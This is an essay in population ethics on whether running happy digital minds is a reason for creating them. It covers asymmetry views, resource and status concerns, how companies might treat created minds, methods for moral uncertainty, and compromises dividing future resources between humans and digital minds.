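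Kent worries that people could misuse such a measure by claiming that the members of a group they dislike are all much the same, and so worth less together. To prevent this, Kent suggests treating any two present-day humans as infinitely far apart, so that no human life counts for less because it resembles another. We can't extend that protection to all digital minds without giving up the idea that copies add less, because some digital minds could be exact copies. But copies that have run for years in different places may differ as much as human twins do, and a company that wanted to delete some of them would have a motive for calling them duplicates.

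## Other reasons for and against creating a happy mind

The strong asymmetry denies only that a mind's own happiness is a reason to create it. Someone who holds this view could still run a happy mind for the variety it brings to the world. A laboratory might also run one because it would find a cure for a disease or keep a lonely person company. These are reasons to help people who already exist, and they are compatible with every version of the asymmetry.

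The interests of existing people can also justify a risk to a new one. Frick uses this idea to answer the objection that any child might turn out miserable. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, he asks which principles people could reasonably reject. A principle that permits procreation exposes each possible child to a tiny chance of a wretched life, while a ban would certainly deprive would-be parents of something very important to them. If we discount each burden by how unlikely it is, the parents' objection to a ban is stronger than the child's objection to permission, even if the child's probable happiness counts for nothing. The argument doesn't easily extend to digital minds, because leaving hardware unused burdens nobody.

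Our projects may also give us reasons to want new people. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that cancer research, social reform and keeping up traditions would lose much of their point if humanity were about to end. The philosopher Toby Handfield similarly thinks that the main reasons to delay our extinction will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. Frick objects that reasons like Scheffler's fade within a few generations, so they can't explain why we should look out for asteroids that might hit Earth thousands of years from now. He also cites Jonathan Glover, who thinks it would be wrong to let humanity die out by taking a drug that made us infertile, even if it also made us blissfully happy.

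### Humanity's survival and digital successors

Many philosophers think avoiding extinction is important because of the number of happy lives that extinction would prevent. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, contrasts this with the view that humanity is itself valuable and that we should conserve it. Frick takes the second view because the first contradicts the asymmetry.

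On Frick's account, something has final value if it is valuable for its own sake. Examples include languages, species and great works of art, and he thinks humanity is another because of its capacities for complex language, moral reasoning, art and science, and its sense of history. Valuing such a thing for its own sake normally involves wanting it to last. He borrows G. A. Cohen's observation that we can't decide to *cherish* something only until something better comes along, though we can decide to value it on those terms. Each generation therefore has a reason to help humanity survive, though other considerations would defeat that reason if future lives were bound to be miserable.

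James Lenman objects that if the traits of white rhinos give us a reason to want the species to last longer, they should also give us a reason to want more rhinos now, which he finds implausible. Frick replies that making more of a valuable thing is only one way of responding to its value. Someone who wants Aboriginal culture in Australia to survive needn't want it to have as many members as possible. We also don't regret that there were no humans in the age of the dinosaurs.

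So while humanity is secure, its final value is no reason to add a happy mind to it. It might be a reason to create digital minds if humanity were about to die out and they could carry on. They could have every capacity on Frick's list. As Finneron-Burns points out in *‘Humanity’*, Nick Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, and Toby Ord would extend the word to any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. On these definitions, digital minds could continue humanity after the last human died.

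Finneron-Burns disagrees. She defines humanity as requiring human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing, so on her view it would end if machines replaced us, even if they could do everything we do. She argues that it matters *to us* that our own kind does these things, even if it makes no difference from the point of view of the universe. But kinship may not depend so closely on biology, since some people might feel it towards an emulation of a human brain.

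Frick's argument seems to support a position between these two. He imagines humans who lay eggs and vanish before their young hatch, so that each generation knows nothing of the last. The species survives, but much of what makes humanity valuable is lost. Digital minds that learned our languages and continued our sciences might preserve more of that value than these humans would. Minds that started afresh on an isolated machine would preserve very little, however happy they were. Cohen's observation also counts against replacing humans just because something better is available, as Shiller proposes. On this reading, digital successors could save part of humanity if it had no other way to continue, but we wouldn't have reason to end humanity just because they were better than us.

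Finneron-Burns also asks what Frick wants us to cherish. If it is individual humans, we could cherish all of them and have no children, and humanity would end. If it is humanity as a whole, it lasts only if new people replace the old, as new trees do in a forest. Frick can accept this, because he needs a reason to create enough people to keep humanity going, and that reason doesn't have to be their happiness.

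A broader claim is that there should be thinking, valuing beings, whoever they are. This would favor running a mind in an otherwise empty universe, but it gives little reason to run a second one. It is also controversial. In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Finneron-Burns argues that contractualists like Scanlon can't count the loss of rational life and civilization as a reason against extinction, only the pain, deaths and psychological trauma of people who exist.

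### Claims that begin once a mind exists

A happy mind could still make strong demands on everyone else. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Agar (2012) argues against creating "post-persons", beings who count for more morally than we do. Agar discusses enhanced humans, but the argument could apply to digital minds too. Shulman and Bostrom call such a digital mind a super-patient, to distinguish it from a super-beneficiary.

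Agar infers that post-persons are possible from the levels of moral status we already recognize. Rocks have none, sheep have some and persons have more. Since the capacity for reasoning can improve without limit, it would be surprising if there were no higher level. Agar thinks we can't describe what would qualify a being for that level, because anyone who fully understood the necessary kind of reasoning would already be capable of it. Three levels are little evidence for a fourth, and the philosopher Allen Buchanan holds that all persons have the same moral status, however clever they are.

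Agar thinks post-persons would endanger humans even if they treated us exactly as we deserve. Most of us accept that it can be right to sacrifice a few people in an extreme emergency, such as a nuclear accident that would destroy a town. We don't accept lethal experiments on people just to produce medical benefits, but we do accept them on monkeys. If we are protected from such experiments because no one has a higher moral status than ours, post-persons might be entitled to experiment on us. We could then complain about the earlier decision to create them, though not about their decision to experiment. Agar thinks we have no obligation to create post-persons, so "we avoid creating their needs by avoiding creating them."

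This argument is much weaker if people's own capacity to reason protects them from such experiments, because they would keep that capacity when cleverer beings arrived. Agar considers this possibility, but thinks our treatment of animals is evidence against it. Anyone who thinks we are wrong to experiment on monkeys will draw a different lesson.

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, gives two replies. The first concerns Agar's claim that we would get little in return for our sacrifices, just as monkeys used in Parkinson's research would get the resulting treatment only after every human patient. Douglas replies that we often mistreat animals, whereas Agar assumes that post-persons would never mistreat us. The relevant comparison is therefore with animals treated as morality requires, which might not be worse off for our existence.

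Douglas also replies that the value of the new lives might outweigh the harm. In Douglas's example, a God-like observer could add people to a world with all the present animals but no humans. The animals would be worse off, but many of the people would have rich and fulfilling lives. Douglas doesn't think adding them is clearly wrong. But those lives can be weighed against the harm only if good lives can help to justify creation. On the "hard" version of the asymmetry, they can't make up for harm to existing beings, so Agar's conclusion is much easier to defend for someone who accepts that version.

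Humans could lose out even if digital minds had no higher status than ours. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a universal basic income for people who have lost their jobs to AI. Suppose a fund pays 1,000 humans 2 units a year each, which is twice what a human needs to survive. A digital mind needs only 1/120 of a unit, the same ratio as in their energy example. The fund stays the same size, and everyone gets an equal share:

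| Humans | Digital minds | Payment to each | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 2 | Two years of living costs for a human |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.2 | About ten weeks for a human, or 24 years for a digital mind |
| 1,000 | 239,000 | 1/120 | About three days for a human, or one year for a digital mind |

Since a payment of 0.2 is far more than a digital mind needs, the minds can afford to keep copying themselves until they reach the situation in the last row. Humans starve in this example because the fund gives everyone the same amount, not because anyone treats them as less important. If the fund paid whoever would get the most life from the money, humans would lose their payments even sooner.

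The asymmetry concerns only whether to create a mind, so it doesn't protect humans from duties to minds that already exist. Their welfare gives us reasons to act, as anyone else's does. Someone who thinks there was no reason to create them can't use that to justify letting them die, just as a government can't refuse to feed children because their parents had no reason to have them. A company could therefore impose large duties on people who had no say in what it created.

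A defender of the asymmetry can count these foreseeable losses against creating the minds. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that this defense may fail if the humans who would lose out belong to a later generation, because creating the minds will probably change which humans are born. If a person-affecting view allows us to choose worse-off people over different, better-off ones, it may then imply no duty to refrain from creating the minds.

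Limits on copying would help. Shulman and Bostrom observe that if humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, we would surely regulate the practice, perhaps by requiring parents to put down a deposit to cover each child's needs. Similar rules for digital minds needn't be discriminatory. If such rules were reliable, the basic income example would be a reason to create fewer minds, or to settle the rules first, rather than to create none.

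### Conklin's argument from finite resources

Conklin (2023), in *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?*, asks whether we could have a duty to create digital minds. Conklin thinks we probably have no such duty on a Kantian view, which is concerned with rational beings who exist or will exist. We may well have one on a utilitarian view, because super-beneficiaries could greatly increase total pleasure, but Conklin argues that stronger reasons override this duty.

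The argument is modeled on Colin Hickey, Travis Rieder and Jake Earl's argument that we should lower birth rates because climate change threatens humanity's survival. Digital minds need hardware, which requires rare earth metals and a lot of energy. Hardware wears out, and if we can't recycle the metals fast enough, we will eventually be unable to replace it and the minds will die. A small enough human population, by contrast, could live on renewable resources alone. The energy used by digital minds would also worsen climate change, and the resulting fires and floods would threaten their computers as well as us. Conklin concludes that we may have an overall duty *not* to create digital minds.

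Much of this depends on current technology. If digital minds become as cheap to run as Shulman and Bostrom expect, a shortage of energy would be a reason to prefer them to additional humans. Two of the paper's claims are also in some tension. Conklin suggests early on that a mind spread across millions of devices could survive losing many of them, but later argues that AI is fragile, noting that a spilled cup of water can ruin a computer.

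A more serious problem is that a finite supply of metal limits how many minds can ever live but doesn't show that none should. Suppose there is enough for a million happy lives. Using it all would leave none for the next mind, but leaving it in the ground wouldn't help that mind either. When the hardware fails, the existing minds lose any further life they could have had. That may be very bad for them, but it doesn't follow that their lives weren't worth living. The utilitarian view behind the duty to create happy minds implies that we should use the metal as efficiently as possible.

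The danger to humans is the stronger part of the argument, because harm to existing people matters on every view in this debate. But the comparison with human births supports only a smaller population, and Conklin allows that the pause in human reproduction might be temporary. The comparison gives hardly any reason to leave a happy mind switched off if the hardware already exists and there is clean power to spare.

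### Minds made for use

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that a company can wrong a mind through the way it creates that mind and its purpose in doing so. They imagine a company called OpenMind that builds Emma, an emulation based on brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To make her safe and useful, OpenMind deceives her about where she is, erases her memories and puts her under stress whenever she has unwanted thoughts. The process takes millions of subjective years, after which OpenMind sells her labor.

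Loving parents also create someone who will suffer, so Bradley and Saad have to say what makes Emma's case different. They point to several features:

- OpenMind creates her for use, with no plan to love her or make her happy for her own sake.
- It can foresee the harms it will inflict, and that most of them won't be for her benefit.
- Those harms are far greater than the ones in a typical human life.
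- It may have to create and destroy many failed versions of her first.
- A company has no welfare, so creating Emma can't enrich its life as raising a child can enrich a parent's.
- The danger she poses to humanity undermines any appeal to a freedom to procreate.

Bradley and Saad rely on these features together. This is sensible because many parents have wanted children partly to help on the farm. The case against OpenMind therefore doesn't require the view that having children is generally wrong.

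OpenMind might answer that Emma's life is good overall, perhaps because its pleasures make up for its harms, and that the only realistic alternative was never to create her. Bradley and Saad doubt that companies would pay for so much pleasure, just as most farmers don't pay to give their animals happy lives. They also argue, borrowing an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, that having helped a colleague get a large raise doesn't justify punching her in the nose. And pleasure for later versions of Emma can't make up for what happened to earlier ones, any more than a thief can make up for a theft by giving a present to a stranger.

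But the colleague could have had her raise without the punch. If OpenMind could have treated Emma better and didn't because of the cost, the comparison is good. If no gentler process could have produced her, she couldn't have had the good parts of her life without the harms, and the non-identity problem arises again. The complaint is then harder to state, although most of us would still think badly of OpenMind.

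A company could also try to design minds that enjoy being used. Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, an example from Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza of a conscious scientific instrument that longs to dive into the sun to collect data, and feels intense pleasure as it does so. On a hedonist or desire theory, its life might go extremely well. But if its mission were trivial, its willingness to die would show a lack of self-respect, and its designers may also have denied it the chance to reflect on its values and change them. Emma's consent would be even more doubtful. Her training would have to produce that consent, so she couldn't have given it before the training began, and she couldn't be properly informed while OpenMind was deceiving her.

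These objections are awkward for a defender of the asymmetry who wants to create digital minds to benefit existing people. Those benefits will usually come from the minds' work, which also gives a company a motive to mistreat them.

### Whether a reason is outweighed or absent

Any of these arguments could lead someone to leave a happy mind uncreated without accepting the asymmetry. To tell whether the mind's happiness was a reason that something else outweighed, or was never a reason at all, we can ask what would happen if the obstacle disappeared:

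| Argument against creating the mind | What would remove the obstacle |
|---|---|
| Agar: its claims would outrank ours | A mind with no higher moral status than a human |
| Shulman and Bostrom: cheap minds could absorb shared resources | Reliable limits on copying, or resources that are not scarce |
| Conklin: it would use up materials and endanger survival | Recyclable hardware and clean energy |
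| Bradley and Saad: its makers would wrong it | Makers who create it partly for its own sake and treat it well |

In the idle-hardware case, we can suppose that all these obstacles are gone. On the utilitarian view Conklin considers, we then have a duty to run the mind, which the obstacles had only outweighed. On Frick's view, removing the obstacles makes it permissible to run the mind but still gives us no reason to do so. Agar's argument combines the two ideas, since it starts from the lack of an obligation and adds a drawback.

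Bradley and Saad's objection doesn't fit neatly into either category. It rules out one way of creating Emma, whether or not her happiness is a reason to create her in some other way. Wronging her can't simply be weighed against the good in her life, and a large benefit to someone else wouldn't make it acceptable in the ordinary way.

The difference also affects what we should do while the obstacles remain. If the happiness of digital minds is a reason to create them, but scarcity outweighs it, we also have a reason to invent recyclable hardware so that more of them can live. Someone who holds the strong asymmetry may want the same hardware for the sake of the climate, but not for the sake of the happy minds it would make possible.

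## Deciding while unsure which view is right

Every view of population ethics so far has serious problems, and a laboratory may have to decide how to use its hardware before philosophers agree on one. Its engineers could know every relevant fact about a happy mind and still be morally uncertain whether its happiness is a reason to create it. For example, someone might be 10% confident in the total view and 90% confident in a view that gives new happiness no weight.

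One proposal is to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. People insure their homes even though they will probably never make a claim, because a fire would cost far more than the premium. Similarly, we can multiply how much better or worse an option is on each moral view by our confidence in that view, then add up the results. Greaves and Ord call this sum expected moral value in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* (2017). The book *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defends this kind of approach.

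Suppose a laboratory could run a mind with welfare of +100, but doing so would lower existing people's welfare by 1. On the total view, running it makes the world better by 99. On the view that new happiness has no weight, it makes the world worse by 1. If the laboratory has 10% confidence in the first view and 90% in the second, the expected value is 0.1 × 99 − 0.9 × 1 = +9. By expected value, it should run the mind, even though it is 90% confident that this makes things worse. If *p* is its confidence in the total view, the expected value is 99*p* − (1 − *p*) = 100*p* − 1, so running the mind breaks even at 1% confidence.

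If the hardware would otherwise sit idle, running the mind displaces no other use, and the expected value is 100*p*. Any confidence in the total view, however small, then favors running the mind, because a view on which both options are equally good does not affect the sum. The result could change if the laboratory also gave some weight to a view like Benatar's, on which being created would harm the mind.

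Many defenders of neutrality, however, say that the two options are incommensurable rather than equally good, which leaves no number to put into the sum. Greaves and Ord set such views aside because they don't know how to include them in a fully general theory. This is a large gap, since it leaves out some of the most careful versions of neutrality.

### Why large numbers favor the total view

If the laboratory could run more minds at +100 for the same total cost of 1, it would need less and less confidence in the total view:

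| Minds at +100 | Change on the total view | Change if new happiness has no weight | Break-even confidence in the total view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +99 | −1 | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | +99,999 | −1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | +99,999,999 | −1 | 1 in 100 million |

If creating each mind reduced existing people's welfare by 1 unit, the break-even point would stay at 1% however many minds were created. But there is a limit to how much existing people can lose, while the number of new minds could keep growing. Greaves and Ord show that for this reason the total view "overpowers" many of its rivals once enough lives are at stake.

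Greaves and Ord's examples concern human beings. Suppose everyone alive could give up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, with seven billion new people every century, about 70 trillion future lives are at stake. On the total view, the reduction in risk is worth 700 million lives, and the sacrifice is equivalent to seven million. The net gain is 99 times the sacrifice, so about 1% confidence in the total view is again enough to favor making it. In a second example, people accept a 10% lower quality of life for a century to settle 100,000 planets. Greaves and Ord calculate that confidence of about 1 in 100 million would be enough.

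The average view loses influence in a different way, as the population grows. If ten billion people are at +150, adding a mind at +100 lowers the average by about five billionths of a unit, while on the total view it still adds the full 100. Variable value views show the opposite pattern, since they resemble the average view only when the population is large.

Critical-level views remain influential because they also count every additional life in full. Greaves and Ord point out that spreading confidence over several critical levels works like accepting a single level, the average weighted by confidence. If someone is 40% confident in the total view, which has a critical level of 0, and 10% confident in a critical level of 20, the combined level is 4. Creating a trillion minds at +100 would still be an enormous gain, but creating a trillion at +1 would be an enormous loss. Someone uncertain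 in this way therefore has much less reason to create vast numbers of barely happy minds than the total view implies.

A strict version of the asymmetry could also avoid being outweighed by the total view when populations are large. The person-affecting views that Greaves and Ord consider give no weight to the misery of new people or to their happiness. Suppose instead that new misery counts in full and happiness can't offset it, and that each new mind has a 10% risk of a life at −100 and otherwise has a life at +100. A launch is then worth +80 per mind on the total view and −10 on the strict asymmetry. With 10% confidence in the total view and 90% in the strict asymmetry, the expected value is 0.1 × 80 − 0.9 × 10 = −1 per mind, and launching a trillion minds multiplies that loss by a trillion. Larger numbers therefore help the total view only against views on which the case against launching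 doesn't grow with the population.

### Whether the views share a scale

All these sums assume that a unit of value on one view is worth as much as a unit on another. Greaves and Ord illustrate the difficulty with a choice between four people at an average of 50 and sixteen people at an average of 25. The first population is better by 25 on the average view, and the second is better by 200 on the total view. If we are equally confident in both views, the second population seems to win. But the average view gives us no reason to measure averages in those units. If we multiply them by a million, the average view still ranks the options in every choice the same way, but the first population now wins.

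One solution is to compare the views using something they agree on. The total view and the view that gives new happiness no weight can agree on the value of benefiting an existing person, and disagree only about whether new people's welfare counts too. The sum of +9 relies on this comparison, which is fairly natural here.

Another solution is to rescale the views so that the same amount is at stake on each. If we do this for each choice separately, running the mind at a loss of 1 to existing people scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.8, and the laboratory should leave it off. Running a million minds for the same loss would also score −0.8. We could instead equalize the stakes over a wider range of choices, so that a view could still have more at stake in some choices than in others. Greaves and Ord say that, for methods of this general kind, "all bets are off" about whether the total view would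 dominate in practice.

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, show how much the choice of scale for comparing moral views can matter. They divide their confidence equally between three utilitarian views that disagree about whether there is a limit to how good or bad the world can be. A cautious plan has a 90% chance of a very happy society of a hundred billion people, with the remaining 10% split between extinction and the best achievable future. An ambitious plan has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The ambitious plan is far worse than extinction on one scale and much better than the cautious plan on another.

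They also give a reason not to treat the gap between the best and worst possible futures as equal on every view. In the 1920s, astronomers learned that the universe was vastly larger than they had thought. If the gap were treated as equal on every view, this discovery would have cut the influence of views on which value grows with size to less than a billionth of what it had been. That would be strange, because the discovery meant that more was at stake on those views.

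### When a small confidence decides everything

Even with a shared scale, it can seem fanatical to let an unlikely view settle the decision. Suppose ten billion people at +50 could give up all they have, 500 billion units in total, to create a quadrillion digital minds at +100. The sacrifice has positive expected value if the total view has more than a 1 in 200,000 chance of being right. Someone who was 99.99% sure that new happiness counts for nothing would still have to recommend it.

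Greaves and Ord compare such results with Nick Bostrom's case of Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to reward you with as much welfare as you like. However unlikely the stranger is to deliver, a large enough promise would make handing over the wallet worthwhile in expectation, which seems absurd. They also accept that a tiny confidence that setting cats on fire for fun is good shouldn't outweigh near certainty that it is terrible.

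But they think most choices about population are more like buying insurance. Given the state of the debate, they suggest that an honest inquirer should be at least about 1% confident in the total view or a critical-level view, which is high enough that the method doesn't depend on absurdly small probabilities. They concede that the method still leads to something like the repugnant conclusion, even for someone with far less confidence in these views, and that this is much closer to the mugging. They would respond by changing the method only for extreme cases.

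This is a good reply to the complaint about tiny probabilities. But it doesn't remove the worry that a view we think is 90% likely to be false would override other views whenever enough new minds were at stake, even if it required existing people to give up everything.

### Other ways to decide

The simplest alternative is to act on the view we find most likely. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, object that the answer depends on how we divide up the views. Suppose someone is 60% confident that new happiness is valuable, with 20% each on the total view, a critical-level view and the saturation view, and 40% confident in the strong asymmetry. The asymmetry is then the view they find most likely, although they think it is probably false. If we also divided the asymmetry into the versions that Frick, Roberts and Spencer defend, the most likely view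 could change again.

We could instead choose the option most likely to be permissible. This avoids the problem of counting views, but it ignores how much is at stake. Under this rule, a 51% chance of avoiding a trivial wrong would outweigh a 49% chance of avoiding a terrible one.

Bostrom (2009) proposed a different model, in which each moral view has delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to our confidence in it. Newberry and Ord suggest letting the delegates negotiate and then vote, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Since even a small group might win, the majority has a reason to bargain with it. In our example, the ten delegates for the total view might offer to support other measures that help existing people if the other ninety let the laboratory run the mind.

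*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) makes the bargaining precise using a formula from the mathematician John Nash. For each view, we measure how much better an option is than the outcome if there is no agreement, and raise that gain to the power of our confidence in the view. We then multiply the results and choose the option with the largest product. The views don't need a shared scale, because changing one view's units multiplies every option's product by the same amount and so doesn't change their ranking.

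With 10% confidence in the total view and 90% in the view that gives new happiness no weight, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | The mind costs nothing | The mind costs existing people 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value on a shared scale | Run it | Run it |
| The likeliest view | Either | Leave it off |
| The option likeliest to be permissible | Run it | Leave it off |
| A parliament that reaches no deal | At least a 10% chance of running it | A 10% chance of running it |
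| Nash bargaining | Run it | A lottery with a 10% chance of running it |

The bargaining result in the last column assumes that, without an agreement, each view would get its worst available outcome. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no obviously correct choice for this starting point, and the choice can change the answer.

The lottery also shows a weakness of treating choices separately. If the laboratory faced many choices at once, a bargain could give each view priority on the choices that matter more by its standards, in exchange for concessions on those that matter less. The result can therefore depend on how many choices we consider together, and there may be no principled way to decide which ones to include. Partly for this reason, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer expected value.

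We could also divide our resources between the views. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) describes giving each view a share in proportion to our confidence in it, then allowing trades between the views. Someone 10% confident in the total view would start by allocating 10% of their money to it, which might be spent on creating happy minds. The Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a similar division of a donor's earnings between two charities. This approach protects existing people better than maximizing expected value does, but fixed shares don't account for how much more good the money might do under one view than another.

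### Three ways to divide the future

Shulman and Bostrom apply the idea of compromise to three policies for dividing all future resources between humans and super-beneficiaries:

| Policy | By an ordinary human standard | On the total view |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to humans | Best | A small fraction of the best |
| Everything to super-beneficiaries | Disastrous | Best |
| 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans | Perhaps 90% or more of the best | About 99.99% of the best |

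The third policy does well by both standards because value grows differently with resources under each. On the total view, twice the resources can support twice as many happy minds, so losing 0.01% of the resources reduces the value by only about 0.01%. Extra wealth matters less to humans as they get richer. Once everyone has health, security and interesting things to do, another galaxy's resources may not improve their lives much.

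The 90% figure also depends on enormous growth. If digital minds made the world a million times richer, a 0.01% share for humans would be a hundred times everything we have today. If they made it only ten times richer, that share would be a thousandth of what we have now, and the policy would be catastrophic for humans. So the policy only makes sense for a very rich future, with some protection for humans until then.

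Nash bargaining strongly favors the third policy, the compromise. If each standard's worst policy is scored 0 and its best 1, the compromise scores 0.9 by the human standard and 0.9999 on the total view. Nash bargaining then selects the compromise for any confidence in the human standard from about 0.01% to 90%.

Maximizing expected value on a shared scale can leave existing humans with much less. Suppose all the resources together could support a quadrillion minds at +100, and the 0.01% share would give ten billion existing humans lives at +45. On the total view, using that share for new minds instead would gain 10 trillion units and lose 450 billion, for a net gain of 9.55 trillion. If new happiness has no weight, the change would lose 450 billion and gain nothing. With 10% confidence in the total view and 90% in the other, the expected gain is 955 billion and the expected loss is 405 billion,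 so humans would get nothing.

Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some ways of handling moral uncertainty would lead us to give super-beneficiaries everything. They find it more plausible that we should set aside at least some resources for existing humans, even if it would probably be better not to. They also want any agreement to make it harder to create lives of extreme misery, because that protection matters on nearly every view and humans could flourish without creating such lives.

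### Keeping the bargain

Unlike a compromise between moral views in one person's head, a compromise between humans and digital minds needs enforcement, because one side might later be able to take everything. Shulman and Bostrom think enforcing such a compromise is harder than describing a future in which both do well.

Before any super-beneficiaries exist, someone who holds the asymmetry can refuse to create them unless humans keep a share of resources. Once they exist, the asymmetry no longer protects that share, and a simple utilitarian would want to transfer it to them. Digital minds could also outvote humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that rules might require anyone who copies themselves to share their existing voting power with the copies.

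Shulman and Bostrom also suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the agreement and would design their successors to do so too. This could make the agreement more stable, but it raises the question of whether we may engineer a mind to consent to our privileges. Many people would object to parents who genetically programmed their children to be loyal. They reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, since there may be no natural default, and that a mild respect for humans needn't conflict with its other desires. This reply is more convincing if the mind is free to reconsider the agreement, but that freedom makes the agreement less secure.

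They compare the human share with the support societies give to elderly and disabled people, and with the protection of white rhinos. These comparisons show that a group can have a claim to resources that others would use more efficiently. But the comparisons give less support to an arrangement that humans would impose on digital minds before those minds had any say.

### Trading across moral views

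MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures*, a Forethought essay series, that humanity could survive and still miss most of what the future could offer. In *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay in the series, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether people with different moral views could avoid this by trading.

In one example, people with ordinary moral views turn the Milky Way into a pleasant, free society, and total utilitarians fill every other accessible galaxy with as much welfare as they can. Both groups get nearly everything they want. Such a deal might be possible even if one group were much smaller than the other, because the groups value different things. Groups can also share the same resources; for instance, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create minds with plenty of both.

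Trade helps much less when both sides want as much as possible of everything. Two groups could both accept the total view and still disagree about which minds have the most welfare. Each would want every galaxy for its own design, and a mind that combined the two designs might be mediocre by both standards. Forethought also warns that people may start to want more galaxies once they are rich enough to satisfy their ordinary desires. If so, a share that would be enough for humans now might not be enough later, and an agreement could be easier to reach early.

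Threats could make compromise worse than no contact. Someone who didn't care about digital minds could threaten to create miserable ones unless people who did care handed over resources. Defenders of a strict asymmetry would be especially vulnerable, because on their view no amount of happiness elsewhere could make up for the misery if someone carried out the threat. Forethought therefore recommends trying hard to prevent such threats, even if doing so requires some sacrifice. It also recommends giving small shares of the future to views that are easy to satisfy, which is the reasoning behind the 0.01% for humans.

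MacAskill's response to moral uncertainty is close to the weak asymmetry. In a footnote to *Better Futures*, he estimates that bad things such as suffering should count about four to ten times as much as good things such as happiness. If they count ten times as much, creating 99 minds at +100 and one at −100 would still be worth 9,900 − 1,000 = +8,900. The estimate comes from unpublished work, so it is hard to assess.

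The essay on compromise has drawn little published criticism. In April 2026, *Better Futures Highlight Week* (Tremlett, 2026) invited Effective Altruism Forum readers to send Moorhouse questions and critiques. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts the "humanity forever" view, that a great future must remain recognizably human in its values, with the "worthy successor" view, that it must be radically different from humanity today. The thread allows that the two sides might trade, but suggests that they could disagree profoundly about what should come after advanced AI.

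This disagreement is a problem for the 99.99% policy, which does well by a human standard only if people care mainly about how their own lives and communities go. Someone who wants human values to guide the whole future would see the policy as giving away almost everything, even if the humans in the remaining 0.01% lived comfortably.
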